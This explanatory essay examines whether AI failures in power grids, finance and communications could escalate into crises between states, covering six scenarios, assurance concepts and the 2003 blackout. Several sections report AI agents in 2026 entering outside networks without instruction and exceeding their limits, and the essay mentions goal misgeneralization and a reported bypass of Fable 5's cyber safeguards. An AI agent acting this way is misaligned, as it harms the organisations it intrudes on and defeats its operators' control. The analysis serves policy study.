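# AI failures in critical infrastructure, international instability, and whether assurance requirements would help

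## The argument and its terms

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security, including electricity, water, communications, payments, transport and health care. The electricity grid is the usual example because so much else depends on it. A long power cut stops water pumps, mobile phone masts and shop tills, so a fault inside one company can quickly require a government to respond.

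The companies that run these systems increasingly use artificial intelligence, and some analysts fear that a failure there could grow into a crisis between states. The argument has five premises:

1. An AI system on which a critical service relies fails.
2. The failure spreads, within the same system or into others that depend on it, until the damage is national in scale.
3. A government takes the event for a hostile act by another state.
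4. That government escalates, for instance by retaliating or by putting forces on alert.
5. Assurance requirements, meaning duties on operators and suppliers to justify their confidence in an AI system with evidence, would interrupt this sequence at acceptable cost.

Premises 1 to 4 form a causal chain, and premise 5 is a claim about policy. In that chain, the expected number of escalations in a year is N × s × m × e, where N is the number of serious AI failures that year, s is the share of them that spread, m is the share of those that a government misreads as hostile, and e is the share of the misread failures that lead it to escalate. If s, m and e were each one in twenty (an illustrative figure), one failure in 8,000 would end in escalation. Halving any one factor halves the expected number of escalations, so a measure could help without improving the AI, by containing failures or by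 helping governments recognize them as failures.

The shares probably rise and fall together, though. A blackout during a naval standoff is more likely to be misread and more likely to lead to retaliation than the same blackout in a quiet month, when engineers would look for a broken line. A yearly average would hide that difference.

Someone who finds premises 3 and 4 far-fetched may still favour the requirements, since blackouts do enough harm by themselves. The danger of conflict then adds nothing to the case, and the requirements have to prevent enough outages to justify their cost.

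A shorter route skips premise 2. An AI agent, meaning software that pursues a task by taking its own steps on a computer, might enter a foreign utility's network without anyone having told it to. There is no outage, but the defenders find an intruder whose traffic leads back to a company in a rival country. Intrusions have fewer innocent explanations than outages, so they should be easier to misread. This route is also a problem for premise 5, because the agent may belong to a software company that runs no infrastructure and so would not be covered by rules for grid operators.

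### Where operators use AI

Most of the physical harm in the argument would involve operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. This includes a controller that opens a circuit breaker when the current climbs too high, but not office information technology such as the utility's billing database. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, uses the definition from the US standards institute NIST. It covers programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices that do.

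Energy companies have used AI for decades, though large language models are new, according to Kroposki (2025) in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. Mondaq (2026), a legal news service, reports that power generators use AI to bid into electricity markets, run plants, predict when equipment will need maintenance and detect wildfires. AI is also used for dispatch, the decision about which power stations run and how hard. Outside electricity, banks use models to catch card fraud, and telecommunications companies use them to manage network traffic and spot failing equipment.

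Language models are entering the control room mainly as assistants. Kroposki points out that ordinary bad weather can set off many alarms. An operator has to find the few that matter. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers a tool that answers plain-English questions about alarms and ranks them by urgency. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents eGridGPT, a similar assistant from a US national laboratory, with an alarm tool that runs on the premises instead of in a remote data centre. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026) covers a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal, where a panel that included California's grid operator compared field experience with language models and agents.

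S&P Global (2026) surveyed staff of utilities and of oil and gas companies and found "aggressive and wide-ranging adoption", some of it poorly planned and with inconsistent short-term returns. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, an analyst firm's undated summary, finds adoption growing in forecasting, asset monitoring and planning but limited in real-time autonomous control. These findings are compatible because a survey of adoption counts a maintenance model and an autonomous controller alike. A high figure therefore shows that AI is widespread, but not how much it could break. CISA's own mapping is consistent with this, as it typically places predictive models in the operational layers of a plant and language models in the business networks above them.

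Operators can also acquire AI without deliberately choosing to. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to function. CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, describes an analysis of how vendors are building AI into the main grid-control and outage-management products. Employees also bring in their own tools, which Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO call shadow AI in *SoK* (2026). For example, an engineer might paste a fault log into a public chatbot without anyone recording it. Thapa and colleagues judge that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative AI and agents faster than assurance practices are maturing.

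Regulators are still finding out how utilities use AI. Mondaq reports that, as of August 2026, no US state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations. Only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry, asking electric, gas and water companies how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

### Advice, limited action and direct control

The damage an AI failure can do depends heavily on what stands between the model's output and the equipment.

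Most of the tools just described give advice. A model forecasts tomorrow's demand or ranks the alarms, and a person decides what to do. A wrong forecast does harm only when someone acts on it, but people do act on advice, and they check it less the more reliable it has been. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may miss problems the AI fails to detect, and may lose the skill of running equipment by hand.

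Other systems act automatically within limits. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that balance load or hold a process in a known safe state, and fraud models decline suspicious card payments. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for a careful version of this arrangement, with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to roll back changes and human approval at certain points. Bounds on one system may do little if many identical systems err at once. If many banks shared a fraud model that began declining every card, for example, the error would stop the payment system rather than inconvenience one customer.

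Under direct control, the AI sends commands to equipment or rewrites its control logic without a person approving each step. CISA advises caution because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them", and it recommends limiting active control by AI where no human is in the loop. It also says that operators almost certainly should not use language models to make safety decisions.

On present evidence, few installations are exposed to the version of premise 1 in which an AI system switches off part of a grid by itself. Many more are exposed to the version in which a tired operator accepts a bad recommendation from an AI system. The first version could become more common. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports concern that algorithms could come to bypass human decisions and cause the reliability failures that utilities bought them to prevent.

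### Four causes of trouble

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a fault as a cause, such as a broken part or a design mistake. A fault produces an error, which is a wrong value somewhere inside the system. A failure occurs when an uncorrected error makes the system depart from the behaviour that people specified or expected. Much of safety engineering is catching errors before they become failures.

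Four kinds of cause matter for the argument. One is malfunction, in which a system gives a wrong result even though people set it up as they intended. For example, a model may drift, losing accuracy as the plant around it changes, or a language model may fabricate a plausible reading.

Misconfiguration is a human mistake in the set-up, such as a wrong threshold, an excessive permission, or test data in a live feed. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a hypothetical case. An engineer at a grid operator accidentally puts simulated data, showing a huge surplus of electricity, into a public feed. A utility's software reads the feed and shuts down several large plants within seconds, blacking out the region. The engineer misconfigured the feed, but the software also malfunctioned, since it accepted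 absurd data without checking it. Real incidents are also likely to combine misconfiguration and malfunction.

Uninstructed agent action is a significant step that an AI agent takes beyond its task or limits, and that neither its operator nor an attacker ordered. The main examples are the 2026 breaches of outside companies' systems by AI agents. Unlike an ordinary malfunction, such an action may work correctly in every part, which makes the whole look purposeful to the target.

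The remaining cause is deliberate attack. The five premises concern accidents and so don't cover it, but it matters because an accident can be mistaken for an attack. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical transmission company whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices. An adversary tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure. An operator under time pressure carries it out. If the cause were an out-of-date manual instead, the control room could see the same plausible recommendation, ordinary switching command and strain on neighbouring equipment. The difference would be in records that investigators might need days or weeks to examine. CISA asks operators to prepare response steps for both malicious activity against an AI system and failure of the system itself, and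 to log AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of human users and other machines. Without such logs, even the company concerned may be unable to tell which of the four causes was responsible.

### What assurance means

Premise 5 depends on assurance, which means justifying confidence in a system with evidence and argument. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands. Suppose a supplier sells a controller that can disconnect customers to protect the grid. Two years of good performance would be encouraging, but assurance would require a stated claim about how often the controller might disconnect people wrongly, and reasons for believing that claim that would satisfy a sceptical engineer. A safety case is one way to set out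 those reasons.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the real need. Arnold and Toner's invented utility shows the difference. After the blackout, it installs a new version of the software that discards obviously wrong data. When a heat wave sends electricity prices soaring, the software makes a great deal of money by rapidly shifting production among the plants to exploit price differences. Nobody had included turbine wear in its objective, and dozens of turbines fail in the fifth week of heat. The software met its specification, so it could have passed verification, but an engineer might have noticed the omission during validation.

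Arnold and Toner also use "assurance" more narrowly, to mean the ability to monitor and control a system while it runs. Arms-control specialists use "verification" as short for "compliance verification", which means checking that another state keeps an agreement. This has little in common with testing a controller.

### From accidents to crises between states

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, gave an early version of the worry in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The main justification for the American pursuit of military superiority is deterrence, which Danzig argued reduces attacks but does nothing about accidents. He argued that complex, opaque and interactive new technologies will produce accidents whoever owns them, and that they spread to states with lower safety standards. He thought nobody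 could reliably estimate or eliminate the resulting risk, so he recommended moderating the consequences by designing systems that recover well, planning for inadvertent events, and working with opponents on shared reporting and common contingency plans.

Danzig also thought that keeping humans in the loop was of little and declining benefit, whereas CISA's guidance relies heavily on it. Which view is right depends on whether the person has the time, information and confidence to reject the machine's recommendation. A maintenance planner with a month to decide plausibly does, but a grid operator with seconds may not, in which case the machine's advice has nearly the same effect as direct control.

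Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting every danger from AI into misuse (someone uses AI maliciously) or accident (the system behaves in an unintended way). They added structural risk, in which technology changes the incentives and pressures on people who may all be competent and well-meaning. Their main example concerns strategic stability, which means that rival states feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made submarines and missiles much easier to track, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate early in a crisis for purely defensive reasons, even if no AI system had failed.

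They also showed that apparent accidents can have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. This case is awkward for premise 5, because a better vision system would not have saved the victim, and an assurance requirement that examined only the AI component would have missed the cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that the difficulty is greater between states, because no higher authority can impose a common rule on the competitors.

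Arnold and Toner extended the argument about accidents to civilian systems, including power plants, hospitals and financial markets. They expected severe accidents where competition is intense, many components depend on one another, machines act too fast for people to intervene, users are untrained or distracted, or one model runs in many places. They recommended shared reporting of accidents and near misses, safety research, standards and the capacity to test against them, and international cooperation, including with China. The brief's evidence is uneven because its large disasters are fictional, although real incidents inspired most of them.

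One of the invented stories shows inadvertent escalation, a conflict that grows because one side's actions look more hostile than they were meant to be. An American missile-defence system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors by itself. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. In this story, every link from premise 3 onward is easy to follow because the failing system is a weapon, and its error looks like an attack on the other side's radar. The two blackouts in the same brief stay inside one country, and no foreign government reacts to them. The argument about infrastructure combines these two kinds of story, so it needs a reason why a government would attribute a civilian power failure to another state.

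## The scenarios that have been proposed

Hackers linked to the Chinese government have gained access to American critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *The Big One* (2026), an article on the cyberattacks that officials fear most. If part of the US power grid failed, investigators would therefore have to consider sabotage, and the government would have a reason to suspect China.

Six scenarios build on suspicions of this kind. Some were proposed as warnings about infrastructure. Others apply arguments about weapons or wartime to a civilian failure, and these deserve more doubt because the arguments were originally made to support different claims.

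### A blackout that looks like sabotage

In February 2026, the consultancy Gartner forecast that a misconfigured AI system could shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028 (IT Brief Australia, *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power*, 2026). SecurityBrief UK, another trade publication, gives Gartner's example of a predictive model that misreads patterns of demand as grid instability. In such a case, the model, or an operator who trusts it, might disconnect customers to protect equipment that was never in danger, and the disturbance could spread to neighbouring regions. The forecast is weak evidence that a shutdown will happen, because "could" is compatible with almost any probability and Gartner sells advice on technology risk.

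The blackout has to look deliberate to become an international crisis. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a scenario in 2030 in which power fails over wide areas, people cannot withdraw money, and phone lines are down. U.S. officials suspect an unidentified attacker, partly because the damage seems too widespread and well coordinated to be the work of one adversary. The scenario involves a real cyberattack, but an accident could look much the same on the first day. Banks and phones fail together when they lose the same power supply, so simultaneous failures are poor evidence of coordination.

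The country's leaders then have to decide, before the engineers have finished their work, whether to accuse a rival, put forces on alert or retaliate. In a crisis, waiting may seem to give the attacker time to strike again.

An adviser who knows only that half the US has lost power should still presume an accident and ask for evidence of anything else. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to cause $100 billion of damage through the grid, a cyberattack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. GovAI also found no single narrow technical bottleneck for attackers, so the presumption may weaken as they become more capable.

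The scenario also requires a blackout to coincide with a crisis. If two rivals spent two weeks of each year in an acute crisis and blackouts came at random, about one in 26 would fall in those weeks. The true share could be higher, because companies may run their networks differently in a crisis, for instance by cutting foreign connections, and models trained on normal conditions tend to perform worst in unusual ones.

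### An agent that enters a rival's systems

General Paul Nakasone, former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, raised one version of this scenario with Axios. A state has already broken into systems that supply food and water, perhaps only to keep the access for later use. It then loses control of an AI agent, which causes an outage. The state could truthfully say that it didn't intend the outage, but hardly anyone would believe it because the break-in was deliberate.

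Nakasone thought states understood that attacking the United States directly was dangerous, because it would respond and might not limit its response to cyberspace. This is one reason the experts in the article tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Fear of retaliation can lead a government to restrain its own hackers, but it would not stop a runaway agent.

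In the other version, which skips premise 2, a company's agent enters a foreign network and no state is involved at the start. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that this kind of unauthorized access would be a likely reason for Washington and Beijing to notify each other of an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. In the breaches of 2026, agents entered outside systems without instruction, so this scenario has the best-documented first step of those that begin with an AI failure.

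In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND explored how American officials might decide to respond to such a crisis. Groups of ten to 16 people spent two hours playing senior national security officials. The exercise began with a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. About a week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents under nobody's control were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. The agents could also take over control systems for water and power.

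Over four runs with different participants, people favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else. Many also thought current capabilities would be insufficient. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI models, partly to support attribution, and noted that private companies employ most of the people who could do this.

The exercise had only four runs, and RAND's scenario involved an attack far larger than anything an AI agent has caused. It still suggests that the choice of response depends heavily on who leaders think carried out the attack. It is less informative about how often real leaders would be wrong about this, because the organisers eventually told participants the right answer.

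A company's agent can cause a crisis only if it is able to enter a guarded network, the victim traces it to the rival country, and the rival's government fails to convince the victim that private software acted alone. The last condition may be easy to meet, because a government that was spying through a company's agents would give the same explanation.

### Automated defences that react to each other

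Suppose two rival countries protect their power companies with software that responds to intrusions automatically. In one country, the software misclassifies a burst of ordinary traffic as an attack. It blocks a range of foreign addresses and probes the machines behind them. The other country's software detects the probe and responds the same way. A few minutes later, operators on both sides see what looks like a campaign against their grid, although neither government has ordered anything.

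This scenario adapts an argument about weapons. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for CNAS, warned that competing autonomous systems could interact in unexpected ways or create escalatory spirals. It noted that algorithms, sometimes even simple ones, already interact in complex ways in financial markets. The paper did not work through the case of automated cyber defences, but it said the overlap of AI and cybersecurity was worth exploring and had received relatively little study.

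Whether such a spiral could start depends on what the software is allowed to do outside its own network. If it can only block traffic, it cannot damage a foreign power station. Two such systems would at most cut each other off, which might disrupt payments that used the same connection, but the exchange would stop there. If the software can break into a suspected attacker's machines, the exchange has no such stopping point. The scenario is therefore possible only if both countries let their software act on foreign machines automatically and neither requires a person to be involved after the first few steps.

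A government that noticed the spiral would have to decide whether to switch off its defences during what might be a real attack. A cap on automatic actions, set in advance, would spare it that decision but would slow the response to genuine intruders.

### Brittleness, speed and shortened testing

The rest of Horowitz and Scharre's analysis also concerns military AI, and some of it carries over to civilian infrastructure better than the rest.

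Brittleness is almost the same problem in infrastructure as in military systems. A brittle system performs well in familiar conditions, sometimes better than people, and then fails badly when conditions change. Horowitz and Scharre expected particular trouble where training data are scarce, as with early warning of a nuclear attack. National blackouts are also rare, so a model used to run a power grid may have been trained on thousands of ordinary evenings but no grid collapses. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise treats brittleness as a risk of the technology itself, whatever its use, and warns that the resulting malfunctions can lead to miscalculation and escalation between states.

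Horowitz and Scharre added that machines could not follow broad guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". That was fair in January 2021, but language models now routinely interpret vague instructions. A weaker concern remains, because an agent may understand its limits and still overstep them.

The argument about speed depends more on having an opponent. In war, each side has a reason to hand decisions to machines because the other side may do so. A small accident could then grow beyond control before anyone intervenes. Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". A power grid also acts faster than people can, but an American utility gains nothing by opening its circuit breakers faster than a Chinese one. Speed can make a domestic outage larger without setting off a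 race between states. Cyber defence and financial trading are exceptions because systems in those fields face opponents.

A military that expects its rival to field an untested system has a reason to shorten testing and field its own sooner, and the rival can reason the same way. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that such competition may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. They do not think this outcome is inevitable with AI, because armed forces want equipment that works and their existing procedures may cope with AI after some adaptation.

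Their two civilian examples are self-driving cars and commercial airplane autopilots, where competition to reach the market first appears to have raised the risk of accidents. Electricity companies probably feel less of this pressure, since many have a local monopoly and gain little by being first. But their suppliers compete, and so do the AI companies whose models those suppliers use. A cautious utility could therefore buy a product that its supplier or an AI company had tested in a hurry.

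Horowitz and Scharre also worried that if an autonomous weapon fired on foreign troops, the other side might not know whether any political leader had meant it to. The civilian failure that most resembles their military cases is an AI agent inside a foreign network, because it creates the same uncertainty about intent. A dispatch model that blacks out its own country does not create that uncertainty abroad.

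### A civilian failure that blinds the military

A military might also escalate because it has suddenly lost its warning systems or its means of passing orders. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined how this could happen in war. He studied command, control, communication and intelligence systems, which include early-warning satellites, radars and the links that carry orders. Many of these systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap that is part of what Acton calls entanglement.

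Suppose the United States fires conventional missiles at Chinese targets and also destroys a satellite that could track the missiles. China also relies on that satellite to detect a nuclear attack, so destroying it damages China's nuclear command system. Acton calls this an incidental attack. The United States is not aiming at nuclear forces, but leaders in Beijing might not believe that.

Acton argued that the danger was growing. Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles threaten more of these systems than before. The United States increasingly depends on dual-use equipment, and cost-cutting since the Cold War has left its nuclear command system with less redundancy. All three countries were also developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on an opponent's command systems.

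Acton's earlier article, *Escalation through Entanglement*, describes three pressures that could follow. "Crisis instability" arises when a state fears losing its nuclear forces unless it uses them. "Misinterpreted warning" occurs when a state mistakes a conventional operation for preparation for a nuclear one. The "damage-limitation window" is the time in which a state that expects nuclear war can still reduce the harm to itself, before it loses the systems it would need to do so. Acton was also concerned that states could misinterpret cyber espionage. A similar misreading could occur if the uninstructed agent turned up in a network that carries military traffic.

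Acton writes about deliberate attacks in a war that has already begun, not civilian accidents. The AI scenario stretches his argument by replacing the missile with a power or telephone failure and by allowing the crisis to begin in peacetime. For example, an AI tool at a telephone company might wrongly reconfigure a national network that also carries data from a warning radar. Commanders would lose the radar data without knowing why, and would have to decide whether to wait, raise the alert level or, in the worst case, prepare to launch.

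This could happen only if the radar depended on the civilian network and the radar's backup lines and generators also failed. Acton's essay does not discuss dependence on civilian grids, so it gives no reason to think that such dependence is common. The failure would also have to come when commanders already expected an attack, because otherwise they could ask the telephone company about it.

The consequences of a mistake could be extreme. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened that it might use nuclear weapons in response to nonnuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton thought this threat was disproportionate and likely to look like a bluff. He also reported that China seemed to be considering a policy of launching its missiles while an attack was still under way, which would leave less time to discover that a blank screen had an innocent cause. The simplest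 remedy he proposed was to make defence officials aware that attacks on dual-use systems may have conventional aims. Making them aware that these systems can also fail by accident would take little extra effort.

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the theory of entanglement. They argue that it relies on a false "use it or lose it" logic, and that states have often used dual-capable systems without inadvertently escalating to nuclear war. This record is less reassuring about warning and command systems, because states have seldom attacked those of a nuclear-armed opponent. But if deliberate military action has so rarely led to nuclear escalation, an accidental power cut seems unlikely to do so unless a severe crisis is already in progress.

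### A market failure that looks like economic warfare

In the CSIS story, Americans cannot withdraw money or buy food, but this is only one part of a general collapse. The purely financial scenario seems the least developed of the six. It could begin with trading programs that drive down a country's currency or government bonds as each reacts to the others' sales, or with a shared fraud-detection model that starts declining legitimate payments.

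The first of these failures has already happened on a smaller scale. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour, and automated trading sped up the fall. The crash did not cause an international crisis.

A finance ministry would suspect economic warfare only if the losses fell mainly on one country and some rival had a motive and large holdings to sell. Such a suspicion of China is easy to imagine, because it holds large amounts of US government bonds. The ministry could close the market and wait for an explanation, or it could freeze the rival's assets before the money left the country. Exchanges record who sold what, which should help identify the sellers quickly. Explaining why they sold takes longer. For example, US regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of the 2010 crash.

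If the ministry did retaliate, it would probably impose sanctions or freeze assets. That counts as escalation, but it is much less serious than putting forces on alert.

### A foreign AI model that disappears

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and disabled both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available.

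Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), in Fortune, reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so the account of its terms comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that keep Fable 5's users from the cyber abilities of Mythos, the underlying model. The company replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities.

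The department lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

No AI system failed in this episode, so the scenario does not depend on premise 1. It begins when one government withdraws a working model, and it becomes dangerous if another country's hospitals or power companies cannot run properly without that model. The affected government knows who acted but may mistake a safety measure for coercion.

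Some European politicians came close to that reading. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who called AI critical infrastructure and warned that others can unplug what they control. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, likened the order to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described a step towards making such cut-offs normal. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes that there was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. It suggests that officials may have used export control because it was the only legal tool immediately available, and notes that American users lost the models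 too.

It is less clear how much harm the cut-off did. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, but a hospital that loses access may still be able to treat patients. The model had been public for only a few days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, argued that other models could do most of the same work, and that leading American models were not yet deeply integrated into European public administration or critical infrastructure.

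Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, was more pessimistic, telling Fortune (2026) that almost nobody had taken a cut-off seriously beforehand and that there was no ready alternative. Shamir's view is more convincing for office work, where a user can change models the same afternoon, than it would be for a control room, whose operator ought to test a replacement before trusting it with alarms or switching advice.

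A government that depended on a withdrawn model would have to choose between negotiating for access and retaliating. It might be able to retaliate, because the supply chain for AI chips runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In June 2026, though, the European politicians Nolan quotes mostly called for European models and shared computing capacity, and none proposed retaliation.

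### Which premises the scenarios need

In the table, a precedent is a real event that matches at least part of a scenario. On the public record, none of these events led a government to retaliate against another state.

| Scenario | 1. An AI system fails | 2. The failure spreads | 3. A government sees a hostile act | 4. It escalates | Real precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout that looks like sabotage | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | None known for a national blackout caused by AI |
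| Agent in a rival's systems | Needed, as uninstructed action | Only in Nakasone's version, where the agent causes an outage | Needed | Needed | The 2026 breaches, for uninstructed entry |
| Automated defences that react to each other | Needed, as a false alarm | Needed, between the two defences | Needed | Needed, though software may take the first steps | Only an analogy with trading algorithms |
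| Civilian failure that blinds the military | Needed | Needed, from civilian to military systems | Needed | Needed | None known; Acton's argument concerns deliberate attacks |
| Market failure that looks like economic warfare | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, probably by economic means | The 2010 flash crash, for the market failure |
| Foreign AI model that disappears | Not needed | Needed, from the model to essential services | Needed, as a mistake about motive | Needed | The June 2026 order, for the loss of access |

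## How a fault in an AI system can become a national outage

Most faults on a power grid never affect customers, because operators run the network so that it can lose any one large line or generator and keep working. For premise 2 to hold, a fault must either set off further failures faster than people and protective equipment can contain them, or hit many components at once, including the spares. AI could contribute to either, but the best evidence about both comes from accidents that didn't involve AI.

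### How AI components go wrong in service

A model learns only from the conditions in its training data. When countries went into lockdown in spring 2020, forecasting models trained on earlier years overestimated electricity demand. This did not cause blackouts, partly because a surplus of power is easier to manage than a shortage. A model can also learn the wrong goal from good data. Thapa and colleagues list this as goal misgeneralization, in which a system behaves correctly in normal conditions but turns out to have an unintended goal when conditions change. For example, a battery controller trained in years when high prices nearly always meant a shortage may seem to have learned to support the grid when it has only learned to sell at high prices. Nobody will notice until a market fault raises prices on a day with plenty of power.

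Configuration errors are a much older problem than AI. SecurityBrief UK quotes Gartner analyst Wam Voster, who thinks the next great infrastructure failure may come from "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". An engineer can usually work out what a misplaced decimal would do in a conventional controller by reading the control rule, but Voster argues that even the developers of a complex model cannot always predict the effect of a small change. This applies more to large language models than to a small forecasting model, which an engineer can run on last year's data in an afternoon.

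Bad input data do the most harm where nothing checks them. Control rooms have a good check on electrical measurements, because the power flowing into and out of each substation has to balance. Software called a state estimator compares thousands of readings and flags those that cannot be right. Text has no equivalent check, so if a language model reads a manual written before a substation was rebuilt, nothing in the manual will look wrong.

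If an AI assistant makes 50 recommendations a shift and one in 500 is wrong, an operator who checks them all will find, on average, one mistake every ten shifts. Most people would start checking less. Thapa and colleagues think that general-purpose models make this worse than older automation did, partly because their output is persuasive. A language model can give reasons for its bad advice, while an old forecasting program gave only a number.

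### The grid assistant, step by step

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical transmission company where the trouble begins without any equipment breaking. An adversary has tampered with one of the AI assistant's sources, but an outdated document would have the same effect.

In a hypothetical case, a line fails during a storm and the operator asks the assistant how to relieve an overload. The assistant finds a procedure written before a nearby substation was rebuilt, and recommends closing one breaker and opening another. The steps match the procedure, and the operator carries them out while dealing with forty other alarms.

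Both breakers work properly, but a neighbouring line now carries more power than anyone intended. Thapa and colleagues note that such an action could also alter protection settings, the assumptions behind dispatch, or the order in which engineers investigate problems. Other tools may then reuse the same stale information. If the maintenance planning tool draws on the same documents as the assistant, an operator who uses it to check the assistant's advice will get the same answer. If someone does suspect the assistant, the company and its vendor may not have agreed on who is responsible for it.

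For these reasons, Thapa and colleagues would judge a safeguard by the time between the first unsafe behaviour and its containment, rather than by the detector's accuracy. An alert within one second is of little use if control room operators need an hour to decide how to respond.

The example is only an illustration, however, and it ends with strained equipment, not a blackout. Of the 226 sources in their review, Thapa and colleagues could use 157 on the new capabilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, but only 23 on how AI failures spread between systems, and they call the evidence on spreading sparse. Older accidents provide more evidence on whether an overloaded line is likely to become a national outage.

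### Cascades and the blackout of 2003

When a line fails, the power it was carrying moves to other lines almost instantly. If one of those overloads and fails, its power moves on too. If each failure causes k further failures on average, the first causes k more, those cause k² more, and so on. The expected total is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. That is 2 failures at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 20 at k = 0.95. Once k reaches 1, the sum grows without limit, and the cascade may stop only when the whole grid has failed.

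Cascade sizes vary widely around their average. If the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent random events) with k = 0.9, about 41% of first failures cause no others. The standard deviation of the total number of failures is 30, three times the average. A company could therefore run its grid at k = 0.9 for years, see mostly small incidents, and conclude that the grid was safe.

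On 14 August 2003, a cascading power failure cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A joint US–Canadian task force traced the start to Ohio, where a programming flaw stalled the utility FirstEnergy's alarm software at 2:14 p.m. The operators got no warning that it had stopped. The server running it failed at 2:41. A backup server took over with the program still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. The regional coordinator had its own monitoring tool, but an analyst had switched off its automatic runs at midday to correct bad data and had forgotten to switch them back on.

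Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had not cut back. The first was carrying 44% of its rated load when it failed, the second 88% and the third 93%. Other companies called about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and did not understand what was happening. According to the task force, disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout. That was no longer possible after a fourth line failed just before 4:06. The rest of the collapse took about seven minutes and shut down more than 500 generators.

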